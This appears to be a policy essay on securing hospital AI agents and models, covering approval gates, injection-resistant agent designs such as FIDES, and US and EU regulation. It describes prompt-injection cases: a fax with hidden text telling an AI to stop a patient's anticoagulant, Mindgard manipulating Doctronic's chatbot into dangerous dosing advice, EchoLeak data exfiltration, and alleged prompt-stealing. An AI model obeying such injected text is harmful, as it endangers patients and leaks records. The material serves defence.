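Least privilege depends on each agent having its own credentials. If an assistant works through a doctor's login, it can do everything the doctor can, and the log will not show which of them acted. The council forbids shared human accounts for this reason and wants each log entry to identify both the AI system and the person who authorised its use. It also recommends issuing credentials only when the agent needs them, where the technology allows, so that stolen ones soon stop working. Separate credentials also let the hospital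 cut off one agent without locking out staff.

The council treats what a system can do as separate from how much it decides on its own. A closely supervised assistant that can use other software may be more dangerous than a more independent system that cannot. The council's five-part risk score covers autonomy but has no item for this ability to act, so a hospital that relied on the score alone could miss the difference. Hospitals are also supposed to mark agents in their inventory and apply the extra rules to them.

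### Approval before consequential actions

An approval gate is a point at which the agent's software stops and waits for a person. The agent prepares an action, the software displays it, and nothing happens until someone with the right authority accepts it. The council's minimum list of actions that need approval is long:

- changing the medical record or a treatment plan
- submitting orders for drugs, tests or procedures
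- communicating with patients or their representatives
- opening records beyond the immediate clinical context
- submitting bills or making other financial transactions
- anything that is hard to reverse

By this standard, an agent that books a scan and messages the patient would need a clerk's approval before sending the message. The six national agencies appear to set a narrower standard. Cybersecurity Dive quotes them as asking for human approval "where the cost of error is high", with the deletion of critical records as one example.

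The council's approval rules get stricter as an agent's risk rises. A critical-risk agent needs approval for each consequential action, while a high-risk agent can get approval for a category of actions, with each action logged. A medium-risk agent can carry out routine actions that staff have approved in advance. Approval by category saves time, but a hostile letter could then trigger a harmful action in a category that was already approved.

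Ordinary software should write the approval request, showing the exact drug, dose and patient from the command it is about to run. If the model writes the description, an injected instruction can influence the description as well as the action.

### Letting a document supply content but not choose actions

Approval gates rely on someone noticing a bad action. Other designs are meant to stop text from outside the organisation from triggering one. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be reliably safe with current language models, so each design makes the agent less flexible.

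Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant to summarise a letter from another hospital and send the summary to the patient's family doctor. In the plan-then-execute design, the model writes its list of steps from the doctor's request alone, before it sees the letter. The steps are to open the letter, summarise it and send the summary to the family doctor's address. Software then locks the list, so hidden text in the letter cannot add a step or change the recipient, although it can still change the contents of the summary.

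The dual-model design goes further by splitting the work between a model that plans and uses tools but never sees the letter, and a second model that reads the letter but has no tools. The second model's summary goes into a labelled container, and the planning model can tell the software to send the contents without seeing them. In a more elaborate version, code-then-execute, the planning model writes a short program that sets out the whole task.

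A hospital could process a batch of referral letters using the map-reduce design, in which a separate copy of the model reads each letter and returns only a number or a yes/no answer. Other software then combines the results. A malicious letter can falsify its own result but cannot affect how the system handles the other letters.

The other two designs suit chatbots, where the person typing may be the attacker. An action selector can only choose from a fixed list of actions, such as showing the next appointment or passing the patient to a clerk, and never processes the results of those actions. Context minimisation deletes the user's message once the system has acted on it, so it cannot influence the reply.

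Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply context minimisation to two medical chatbots. One answers questions about medicines from their official leaflets. In the safer version, the model finds the relevant passages, which the patient sees word for word. This prevents anyone from making the chatbot invent advice, but a manipulative question could still make it leave out a warning.

The other chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor and puts the doctor's answer into plainer language. Making the model record the symptoms in fixed fields, with no free text, leaves no room for a hidden instruction. This works only if the symptoms fit the fields, and patients often describe things that no form has a field for.

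### What one system guarantees and what it costs

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft system that builds on the dual-model design. FIDES labels every piece of data with whether it came from a trusted source and who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it:

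readers(*x* + *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If the ward and the pharmacy may read one text, and the pharmacy and the billing office may read another, only the pharmacy may read a text based on both.

Before each action, ordinary software checks the labels against the organisation's rules. One rule allows a consequential action only if it is based on trusted data. Another allows information to be sent only if every recipient is among its permitted readers. A more detailed rule might let an outside letter supply the text of a message but not determine whether the message is sent or who receives it.

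If the planning model read an untrusted letter directly, everything it proposed afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore keeps the letter in a container, as in the dual-model design. When the plan depends on the letter's contents, the second model can return a yes or no, which is too short to carry an instruction.

The main advantage of this protection over a filter is that it does not depend on a model recognising an attack, but it does depend on correct labels and sensible rules. Costa and colleagues prove that the system can stop confidential data from reaching unauthorised people directly, though an observer might still infer something from which actions the agent took. They assume that the user is trustworthy, so the guarantee does not cover a patient who attacks a chatbot by typing to it.

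Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with matching attacks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, but with the checks on, none succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES. FIDES adds other mechanisms to help the agent complete more work under those checks. The table shows the share of tasks each version completed without attacks.

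| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Workplace messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The protected system completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four types, compared with 84% for the unprotected one. Some failures occurred because GPT-4o confused the containers, and using a stronger model, o1, raised the travel result from 41% to 68%. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are designed to prevent.

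Limiting what AI systems can read and do reduces task completion less in newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL, a code-then-execute system, on 112 professional tasks that teams of agents carried out. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Their main finding, that protecting each agent separately does not protect the team, supports the council's fifth principle. One agent may correctly treat a letter as untrusted but then copy part of it into a request to a second agent, which treats the whole request as instructions. In the 949 tests, protecting each agent separately reduced successful attacks from an average of 12.9% to 0.2%, and every remaining attack had crossed between agents in this way. When the researchers also kept instructions and data apart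 in messages between agents, no attacks succeeded, but the completion rate on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

None of these tests used medical tasks. They are good evidence that the designs can block the attacks in the benchmarks, but they give little indication of how much useful work a hospital would lose.

### A faxed letter and two sets of permissions

Suppose a hospital admits a woman who takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. A fax arrives that seems to come from her cardiologist. It contains an ordinary letter and hidden text that instructs any AI system reading it to stop the drug.

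In the first version of the example, the hospital's assistant keeps medication lists up to date and can change orders without approval. When the assistant reads the letter, its model proposes cancelling the anticoagulant. The record system accepts the command because the assistant's credentials are valid. The drug disappears from the list the nurse uses on her evening round, and she has no reason to notice that it is missing. The patient may go without it until a doctor or pharmacist reviews her medicines, and her risk of a clot rises in the meantime. If the assistant's credentials cover the whole hospital, the hidden text could also direct it to change other patients' orders.

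In the second version, the assistant can read the letter and this patient's record, and write a draft note. The hidden text can still make the assistant write in the draft that the cardiologist advised stopping the anticoagulant. But the order stays in place, the nurse gives the evening dose, and nobody else's treatment changes. The assistant also cannot send the patient's details anywhere, provided the software removes links from the draft, since a link can carry data to an outside website.

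A doctor then reads the draft and can check it against the letter, where the visible text contains no such advice. If she trusts the draft instead, she may cancel the drug herself, and the patient is no better off than in the first version. But the tighter permissions have limited the attack to one patient, and it now works only if a doctor makes a mistake.

An approval gate falls between the two. The assistant prepares the cancellation, and the doctor sees a request to stop a named drug for a named patient. This may be safer than the draft note in one respect, because a request to stop an anticoagulant is easier to notice than one sentence in a page of text.

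### Objections and replies

Critics can cite the completion rates as evidence against these limits. Much of an agent's value in a hospital would come from acting on requests in outside letters, but a system like FIDES will block a genuine request from a cardiologist as readily as a forged one. If a clerk has to handle every such case, the hospital may doubt that the agent was worth buying.

How serious this objection is depends on the system's job. A tool that drafts notes or replies loses little under these limits because it doesn't need permission to act. An agent that books appointments from referrals could lose much of its usefulness, although the hospital can recover some of it by using the referral letter to fill in a few fixed fields. Newer models lose less usefulness under these limits, which strengthens the case for them. For high-risk actions such as changing drug orders, some loss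 of convenience seems acceptable.

People can also start approving requests out of habit. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue. The council's long list makes it more likely. If an agent prepared ten changes for each of thirty patients in a day, it would produce 300 requests, nearly all of them harmless. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* adds that agents can act faster than people can review their actions.

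Supporters can reply that the software should ask for approval less often. If it tracks where data came from, as FIDES does, it could request approval only when outside text has influenced a consequential action. Doctors would then see fewer requests and have more reason to read each one. If staff still approved requests automatically, the hospital would gain little more than a record of who approved them, so experiments need to test whether clinicians would catch the bad ones.

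The objection about false summaries is harder to answer. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious email could make their system produce an empty summary without breaking any rule. An organisation could forbid untrusted text in the summary, but then the system could not summarise outside letters, which is what the hospital wanted it for.

Hospitals can reduce this risk by showing the original letter beside the draft summary and linking each statement to the passage it came from. This helps a doctor catch an invented statement but is much less help with an omission, because nothing on the screen prompts her to look for an allergy the summary left out.

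A false statement from an AI system matters more in medicine than in most offices, because a doctor may act on it within minutes. Limiting what AI systems can do offers less protection with image readers and risk scores, which mostly take no actions of their own and so have few permissions a hospital could remove. If someone alters a scan so that the model misses a bleed, the wrong finding itself causes the harm.

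## The case for legal duties on the makers

A hospital that buys an AI image reader usually gets no access to the model's parameters or the scans used to train it. The hospital can test the product from the outside and control who reaches the image archive, but it cannot make the model harder to fool. Supporters of legal duties therefore want the law to require the maker to provide evidence that the product resists attack, before the sale and for as long as hospitals use it.

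The maker can do things that its customers cannot. Its engineers can test the model with white-box attacks and retrain it if it fails. They also know where the training data came from and who labelled it, and it is hard to search for poisoned examples without that knowledge. One thorough test would also serve every customer. Because record vendors supply so many hospitals, duties on a few companies would reach much of the market.

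For an image reader, the evidence could include robust accuracy, the share of test scans that the model still reads correctly when an attacker may change each one by up to a fixed amount:

robust accuracy at *ε* = share of scans for which *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖₂ ≤ *ε*

Here *y* is the correct finding and *ε* is the largest change the attacker may make. When *ε* is zero, the figure is ordinary accuracy. Testers can seldom check every possible change, so they report how the model performed against the attacks they tried. A buyer needs to know which attacks those were. Neither US nor EU law sets a minimum for this figure in medical AI.

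### What hospitals check for themselves

In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested for bias in the same way.

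Hospitals were more likely to run these tests if they developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a health system. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health's summary of the study describes a growing digital divide between richer and poorer hospitals. The pattern fits the claim that buyers struggle to check models they cannot inspect. But hospitals that build models also employ people who know how to test them, which may explain the difference just as well.

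The figures for 2024 from Chang and colleagues look better, with 82% of users evaluating accuracy. However, a hospital could count towards that figure after evaluating only some of its models, and fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of them. Three-quarters also said more than one group was accountable for evaluation, which could mean that several groups review the models carefully or that nobody has the final say.

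Neither study reports how many hospitals tested their models against attack. Probably fewer did so than tested for accuracy, because a hospital already has the records it needs to check accuracy, whereas testing against attack takes specialist skills. Nobody asked the makers what testing they do, so half of the argument is also untested.

### Which rules bind and which only advise

A binding rule creates a duty that an authority can enforce. A proposed rule has no force yet, and advisory guidance sets out what a regulator recommends.

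In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for health record software. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main federal law on the privacy and security of patient data.

| Instrument | Status | Whom it addresses |
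|---|---|---|
| Section 524B, a US statute on the security of connected medical devices | Binding since March 2023 | Device makers |
| FDA guidance on device cybersecurity | Advisory | Device makers |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Advisory, and still a draft in July 2026 | Device makers |
| ONC's transparency rules for decision support | Binding from January 2025, repealed from 28 December 2026 | Makers of certified record software |
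| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding | Hospitals, insurers and suppliers that handle patient data for them |
| Changes to the HIPAA Security Rule | Proposed | The same organisations |
| EU medical device regulations | Binding | Device makers |
| Article 15 of the EU's AI Act | Binding law, but its duties apply to AI medical devices only from 2 August 2028 | Makers of high-risk AI |
| Revision of the EU device regulations | Proposed | Device makers |

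### Device makers in the United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. To bring one to market, the maker must give the FDA a list of its software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale. The maker must also supply updates and patches, and run processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure.

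Many AI systems that read medical images meet this definition, but the duties suit conventional vulnerabilities best. A maker can patch a flawed software library, but an adversarial example can fool a model that has no faulty component to patch. The maker may have to retrain the model, and even that might not stop the next attack.

The FDA's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* recommends that makers submit a threat model, a security risk assessment and the results of security tests, including penetration tests. A maker may use another method that satisfies the statute, but it can expect questions from the FDA's reviewers if it ignores the advice.

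The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives advice specific to AI. It lists data poisoning, evasion, data leakage, and model theft or inversion (reconstructing the model or the data behind it). It also lists overfitting (learning the training examples too closely), bias and performance drift, which an attacker could deliberately cause or exploit. It does not list prompt injection. The FDA has placed the final version on its B-list, for guidance it intends to publish if resources permit.

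### Software outside device law

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including software for hospital administration and some decision support for health professionals. Decision support is excluded only if it does not analyse images or signals and the professional can review the basis for its advice without relying mainly on the software.

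An image reader is therefore a device, while a billing tool is not. Note-writing tools usually fall outside device law too, as long as they only document care. A risk score may or may not be a device, depending on its purpose and on how much of its reasoning a doctor can check. The referral tool that suggests an urgency is harder to classify. Its maker would probably call it administrative software, but the suggestion affects care, and the exclusion for decision support covers advice to health professionals, not to clerks.

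Whether the FDA reviews a tool depends on what the tool is for and has little to do with how exposed it is to attack. The agency reviews software that reads head scans and works inside the hospital's network, but usually not a drafting assistant that reads messages from anyone with a portal account.

ONC's rules covered some tools that the FDA did not review. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the HTI-1 rule applied to predictive tools that developers chose to include in certified record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments, and 99% of them had it in 2024.

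HTI-1 required developers to make 31 "source attributes" of each tool available to its users. These included who built and paid for the tool, the data it learned from, its known limits and how well it performed (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared them to a nutrition label. HTI-1 also required developers to analyse and reduce several kinds of risk, including risks to robustness and security.

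ONC removed both duties in a later rule, HTI-5, published in October 2026 as *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. It did so partly because developers had reported little engagement from most clinical users, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed several of the rule's changes without singling out those on AI. Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in future rules.

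The loss for security is real but modest. None of the 31 attributes covered the results of attack tests, and ONC kept its certification criteria on privacy and security. But the description of the training data helped hospitals judge the risk of poisoning, and the duty to manage security risks was the closest that federal law came, outside device law, to a rule on attacks against predictive tools. A hospital that wants a maker to describe its training data or manage security risks now has to get that by contract.

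The HIPAA Security Rule protects patient data, whether or not the tool handling it is a medical device. Hospitals and their suppliers must guard records against improper access and alteration, so the rule covers a scan that an intruder changes in the archive. But it does not require a model to withstand a misleading fax.

In January 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule that would require encryption, yearly penetration tests and an inventory of technology that handles patient data. Bourque (2026) links the proposal to a rise in large data breaches between 2018 and 2023 and notes that organisations representing providers criticised it. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the projected date for final action has moved from May 2026 to July 2027. Clark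 Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) points out that the new date is only a planning estimate.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

European law is more specific about attacks on models. Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

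The word "appropriate" is vague. Technical standards should eventually define it more exactly, but they are late, as the European Parliament and Council acknowledged in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that postponed the high-risk duties. Article 15 also refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties". A clinic that words its claims to manipulate an insurer's model is authorised to submit claims, so the article may not cover the people Finlayson and colleagues worried about most.

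An AI medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside check by a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated for this work. The notified body examines the AI requirements as part of the device assessment, and the maker can run one quality management system for both sets of requirements. Device law already requires makers to consider information security, so European hospitals have some protection in the meantime, though the device regulations do not mention attacks on models.

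Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* reports that makers of AI medical devices now have until 2 August 2028 to comply, a year longer than before, while the duties for systems on the Act's separate list of sensitive uses begin on 2 December 2027. The list includes the triage of emergency patients and the pricing of health insurance, but not ordinary note-writing. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

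The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, a part whose presence can make a whole product high-risk. Software that serves only to assist users, automate work or improve efficiency no longer counts as one. Many administrative tools will therefore stay outside the high-risk rules in Europe, much as they stay outside device law in the United States.

It is still uncertain whether Article 15 will apply directly to medical devices in 2028. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it will limit because device law protects patients equally well. A separate proposal from December 2025 would remove devices from the Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission later restored particular ones, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The Council of the EU says the European Parliament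 aims to vote on its position early in 2027.

Campaigners and manufacturers had already argued over the same idea during the Omnibus negotiations. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful obligations attached to it. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the industry trade association MedTech Europe, replied that a separate procedure for AI would duplicate existing checks. It gave the example of software that detects cancer in pathology images, whose maker must already prove clinical validity and monitor the product after it is sold.

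That example does not settle the matter for attacks, because proof that software finds cancer on ordinary slides is weak evidence of how it performs on slides that somebody has altered. The manufacturers' case would be stronger if the revised device rules included Article 15's list of attacks.

### Late rules and changing products

Critics of legal duties point out that attackers move faster than legislators. The AI Act will apply to medical devices only four years after its adoption, and the FDA's draft omits prompt injection. Rules can also be short-lived, as with ONC's duties on predictive tools, which lasted less than two years. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU's postponement mostly gave people more time and left in place what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems.

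Supporters can answer that a duty need not name every attack. Article 15 covers inputs designed to make a model err, which seems broad enough to include a fax with hidden instructions. Section 524B requires makers to deal with any vulnerabilities that come to light after the sale. But broad wording makes it hard for a maker to tell how much testing is enough, and two regulators may give different answers.

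Another criticism is that a regulator approves one version of a product and the hospital later runs another. Suppose a company retrains its software that reads head scans to work with a new type of scanner. The new version might resist attacks better or worse than the one the FDA examined, even if it has become more accurate on ordinary scans.

American law partly addresses this through the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that other modifications can still require a new submission.

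A plan could include the same attack tests for every new version, which would address much of the criticism for devices. It would not help with a note-writing tool outside device law, especially one built on another company's language model, because the toolmaker may have little say over when that model changes.

### Weaknesses that arise inside the hospital

The maker of a referral tool can test how its model handles hostile letters. It cannot know that one customer will connect the tool to an open fax line and give it a login that can change drug orders. The hospital makes those choices, and they may matter more to the outcome than the model's own resistance. Responsibility therefore has to follow control:

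| Matter | The maker's part | The hospital's part |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance of the model | Test it with full access and disclose the attacks and results | Check that the tests resemble its own use |
| Training data | Trace the sources and look for tampering | Protect any records it supplies for training |
| Connections and permissions | Design a product that works with few permissions and state the known dangers | Choose the connections and test them |
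| Updates | Repeat the attack tests and describe what changed | Check local settings before relying on the new version |
| Incidents | Investigate the model and warn other customers | Stop the harm and review affected patients |

The AI Act makes a similar division. Organisations that use high-risk systems must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs they control. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the maker's duties. American device law imposes no such general duties on hospitals that use AI.

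A sharp division of duties could let a maker write instructions so restrictive that almost any attack would involve some departure from them, and then blame the hospital. A maker that sells a product for reading referrals should expect some to come from strangers, so its tests should include hostile letters even if the instructions advise against an open fax line.

### Who pays for the evidence

Small companies may struggle to pay for this evidence. The European Commission counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe and estimates that about 90% are small or medium-sized, most of them with fewer than 50 employees. If the cost of attack testing drove many of them out of the market, hospitals would depend on fewer suppliers, and a single flaw would affect more patients.

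The EU has made some allowance for this. The Digital Omnibus extends a simplified form of quality management to all small and medium-sized firms, where previously only the very smallest could use it. This reduces paperwork but does not change Article 15. Regulators could help more by publishing a standard set of attack tests, so that a firm with 20 employees would not have to design its own, and by reserving the most demanding tests for products whose errors can injure a patient.

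The cost of such duties is unclear. The US government expects HTI-5 to save more than $1.5 billion, but that figure covers every requirement the rule removed, most of which had nothing to do with AI.

Leaving the checking to customers could give hospitals more work while they pay as much as before for their software. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC assumes developers will invest their savings in new technology rather than directly cut prices. The survey by Nong and colleagues suggests that the hospitals with the least money are the least likely to do this checking.

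## The case that other risks come first

A hospital that cannot afford to check its AI for accuracy will find it even harder to afford attack testing. Some critics think it should spend the money elsewhere for now. They accept that researchers can fool medical AI, but point out that hardly anyone has documented a deliberate manipulation outside research, that criminals have easier ways to attack a hospital, and that AI makes harmful mistakes even when nobody attacks it. If a hospital can fund one more safety project this year, they would rather it practised working without computers than hired a red team to test its AI with malicious faxed letters.

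### Easier routes for an attacker

Manipulating an AI model would usually take more skill than conventional attacks or fraud, and give a less certain result. A criminal who wants money can buy a stolen password and launch a ransomware attack without knowing anything about AI. The 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for much of American medicine, began with stolen login details. A thief who wants medical records can use a stolen login to copy them directly. A clinic that wants to overcharge an insurer can enter a false billing code, and an employee who wants to hurt a patient can change a drug order.

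Finlayson, who was lead author on the 2019 *Science* article about motives for attacking medical AI, largely agrees. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), he asks whether such attacks are the biggest concern about machine learning in healthcare and answers "Nowhere close!" He worried more about bias, overdiagnosis, models that fail on a new group of patients and models that learn misleading patterns. He also doubted that many people would attack diagnostic software to hurt patients, because hackers had known how to interfere with pacemakers for over a decade and few seemed motivated to do it.

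Finlayson and his colleagues wrote the article mainly because senior people at hospitals and insurers, who were investing heavily in machine learning, generally did not know that adversarial examples existed. He called attacks on images hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image models to approve anything. In billing, however, providers were already trying combinations of codes until they found ones that paid better, and some were investing in software to do it. He thought this arguably counted as an adversarial attack, though a technically boring one.

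The argument about easier routes has become weaker since 2019. It is still strong for scans, because an outsider who has broken into the network to alter one could do something more profitable there. It is weaker for a language model that reads faxes or portal messages, because an attacker can send those without a password. A patient who wants an earlier appointment can still exaggerate her symptoms more easily than she can hide text in a referral. But for someone who wants an AI agent to send out other patients' records, hiding text could be easier than stealing a login.

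### Attacks and workarounds

Even in billing, where people clearly do shape the inputs, "attack" may be the wrong word. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, argues that a doctor who changes an input may be correcting a faulty system. He calls this a workaround. Let *x* be the original claim, *x′* the changed one, *f* the insurer's model and *y* the correct decision. The difference is then:

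attack: *f*(*x*) = *y*, but *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*

workaround: *f*(*x*) ≠ *y*, but *f*(*x′*) = *y*

Suppose a doctor orders a scan that her patient's policy covers, and the insurer's model rejects the claim because the diagnosis code is unusual. She resubmits it with another code that is also accurate, and the model approves it. The patient gets his scan, but in the insurer's logs the claim looks just like an evasion attack.

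Researchers in a laboratory know the correct label, *y*, because they chose the test cases, but in a clinic often nobody knows it. When specialists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, no one can say whether changing the photograph made the model's answer wrong or right. Intent might distinguish an attack from a correction, but machine learning has no way of defining intent. Slee points out that if every attempt to influence a model is an attack, then putting effort into a CV that a model will read is an attack too.

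Workarounds are common wherever software takes over decisions from staff. Slee cites research by the legal scholar Jennifer Raso on welfare caseworkers in Ontario, who lost much of their say over benefits to an automated system. They learned to enter clients' details in ways that produced the decision they thought the law and the client's needs required. He also cites an older article on American doctors whose duty to patients conflicted with insurers' coverage rules. The article mentions the suspicion that some insurers routinely refuse claims they would approve on appeal, knowing that many doctors have no time to appeal.

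Slee fears that some defences would do harm. He objects to the proposal to fingerprint images at capture because it would leave doctors less room for judgement and make it harder to resist an insurer trying to pay less. In his view, treating billing as a security problem, with the doctor as the likely attacker, means adopting the insurer's point of view.

This objection seems overstated for fingerprints. A doctor could still choose which photograph to send, pick the more favourable of two accurate codes, or appeal. She would lose only the ability to alter a stored image unnoticed, which an honest doctor rarely needs. The objection is stronger against an insurer that flags doctors for resubmitting claims with different codes. The insurer could avoid punishing workarounds by checking whether the claim is true, whatever its wording, and by offering a quick appeal to a person.

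Slee does not conclude that organisations should wait, and he also criticises Finlayson and colleagues for their patience. He argues that if an organisation installs AI without counting the cost of overseeing it, the software will look cheaper than the doctor it competes with, and the organisation will have to pay for oversight later. This supports early governance, provided that governance covers the conduct of insurers and suppliers as well as doctors.

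### The record to December 2026

Researchers have demonstrated many more attacks since the *Science* article. But there still appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a patient being harmed because someone manipulated a healthcare organisation's AI.

Most of the evidence on adversarial attacks comes from research on models outside hospitals, and some of it can look like a record of real attacks. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026). The article describes an experiment in which doctors used prompt injection on language models that were advising virtual patients. No real patient received the advice, so counting database entries as attacks would overstate the number of real ones.

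**Doctronic.** Researchers have also manipulated products in public use. In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the first state-approved programme in the US to let an AI system take part in decisions on renewing prescriptions. Doctronic, which supplies the system, also runs a public chatbot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that the security firm Mindgard tested the chatbot that month. By giving it invented news from regulators, the testers got it to triple the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin, present methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment and claim that the authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines.

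Mindgard says it reported the flaws to Doctronic on 23 January and received an automated message that the company had resolved the issue. It wrote again on 27 January to say the flaws were still there, and Doctronic's support team closed the ticket a second time.

In *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told MedCity News that the Utah system works differently from the public chatbot. It identifies the drug from the patient's records and can renew only medicines that a clinician has already prescribed and that are on a list of 190. It cannot change a dose, and the programme excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin. Someone might persuade the chatbot to promise a prescription, but that would not alter the software that issues prescriptions. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate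 version existed.

Mindgard's test is good evidence that a user could make the public chatbot give dangerous advice, but not that anyone could obtain a wrong prescription in Utah. A user who did this would mostly be misleading herself, although Axios notes that the manipulation could also affect a medical summary, which a doctor might later rely on. Outside Utah, a doctor reviews each prescription before authorising it.

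Both companies have an interest in the dispute, since Mindgard sells security testing for AI and Doctronic sells the product. Utah's AI policy office supports Doctronic's account and says it knew of such risks before the pilot began, but the doctors who review the pilot's results are Doctronic employees. If Doctronic's account is accurate, the Utah system is a practical example of limiting what a model can do.

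EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general office assistant. SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the firm Aim Security found a way to make Copilot send out an organisation's data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it in 2025.

The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that the vulnerability had been used maliciously. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reported Microsoft's statement that attackers had not accessed sensitive user data. The public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) also lists exploitation as "none", but the US cybersecurity agency CISA made that assessment on 14 June 2025, three days after the record first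 appeared, so it may not reflect later discoveries. Microsoft hosted the service, so it was better placed than its customers to look for earlier attacks.

None of these reports identifies a healthcare victim. EchoLeak still matters to hospitals because this kind of weakness can exist in ordinary office software that a hospital never thought of as medical AI.

The closest case to malicious use with a victim is a dispute between companies. OpenEvidence (2025), which runs an AI platform that answers doctors' medical questions, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. It accused Pathway of using dozens of prompt injections to extract confidential information and build a copy of the product. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), Pathway allegedly got access by posing as a medical provider in Florida.

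OpenEvidence made similar allegations against two other companies, Doximity and Veracity Health, in June. After Doximity bought Pathway, OpenEvidence dropped the first suit and said it would pursue those allegations in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It settled the Veracity case on terms that were not immediately available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

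Doximity replied that OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", as quoted in Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. A federal judge has since let OpenEvidence's computer-fraud claims go ahead, along with Doximity's counterclaims for defamation and false advertising, Bloomberg Law reports. By then OpenEvidence had dropped its trade-secret claims. The judge's decision does not establish that the attacks happened. If they did, OpenEvidence lost confidential information, but nobody has alleged that a patient received bad advice as a result.

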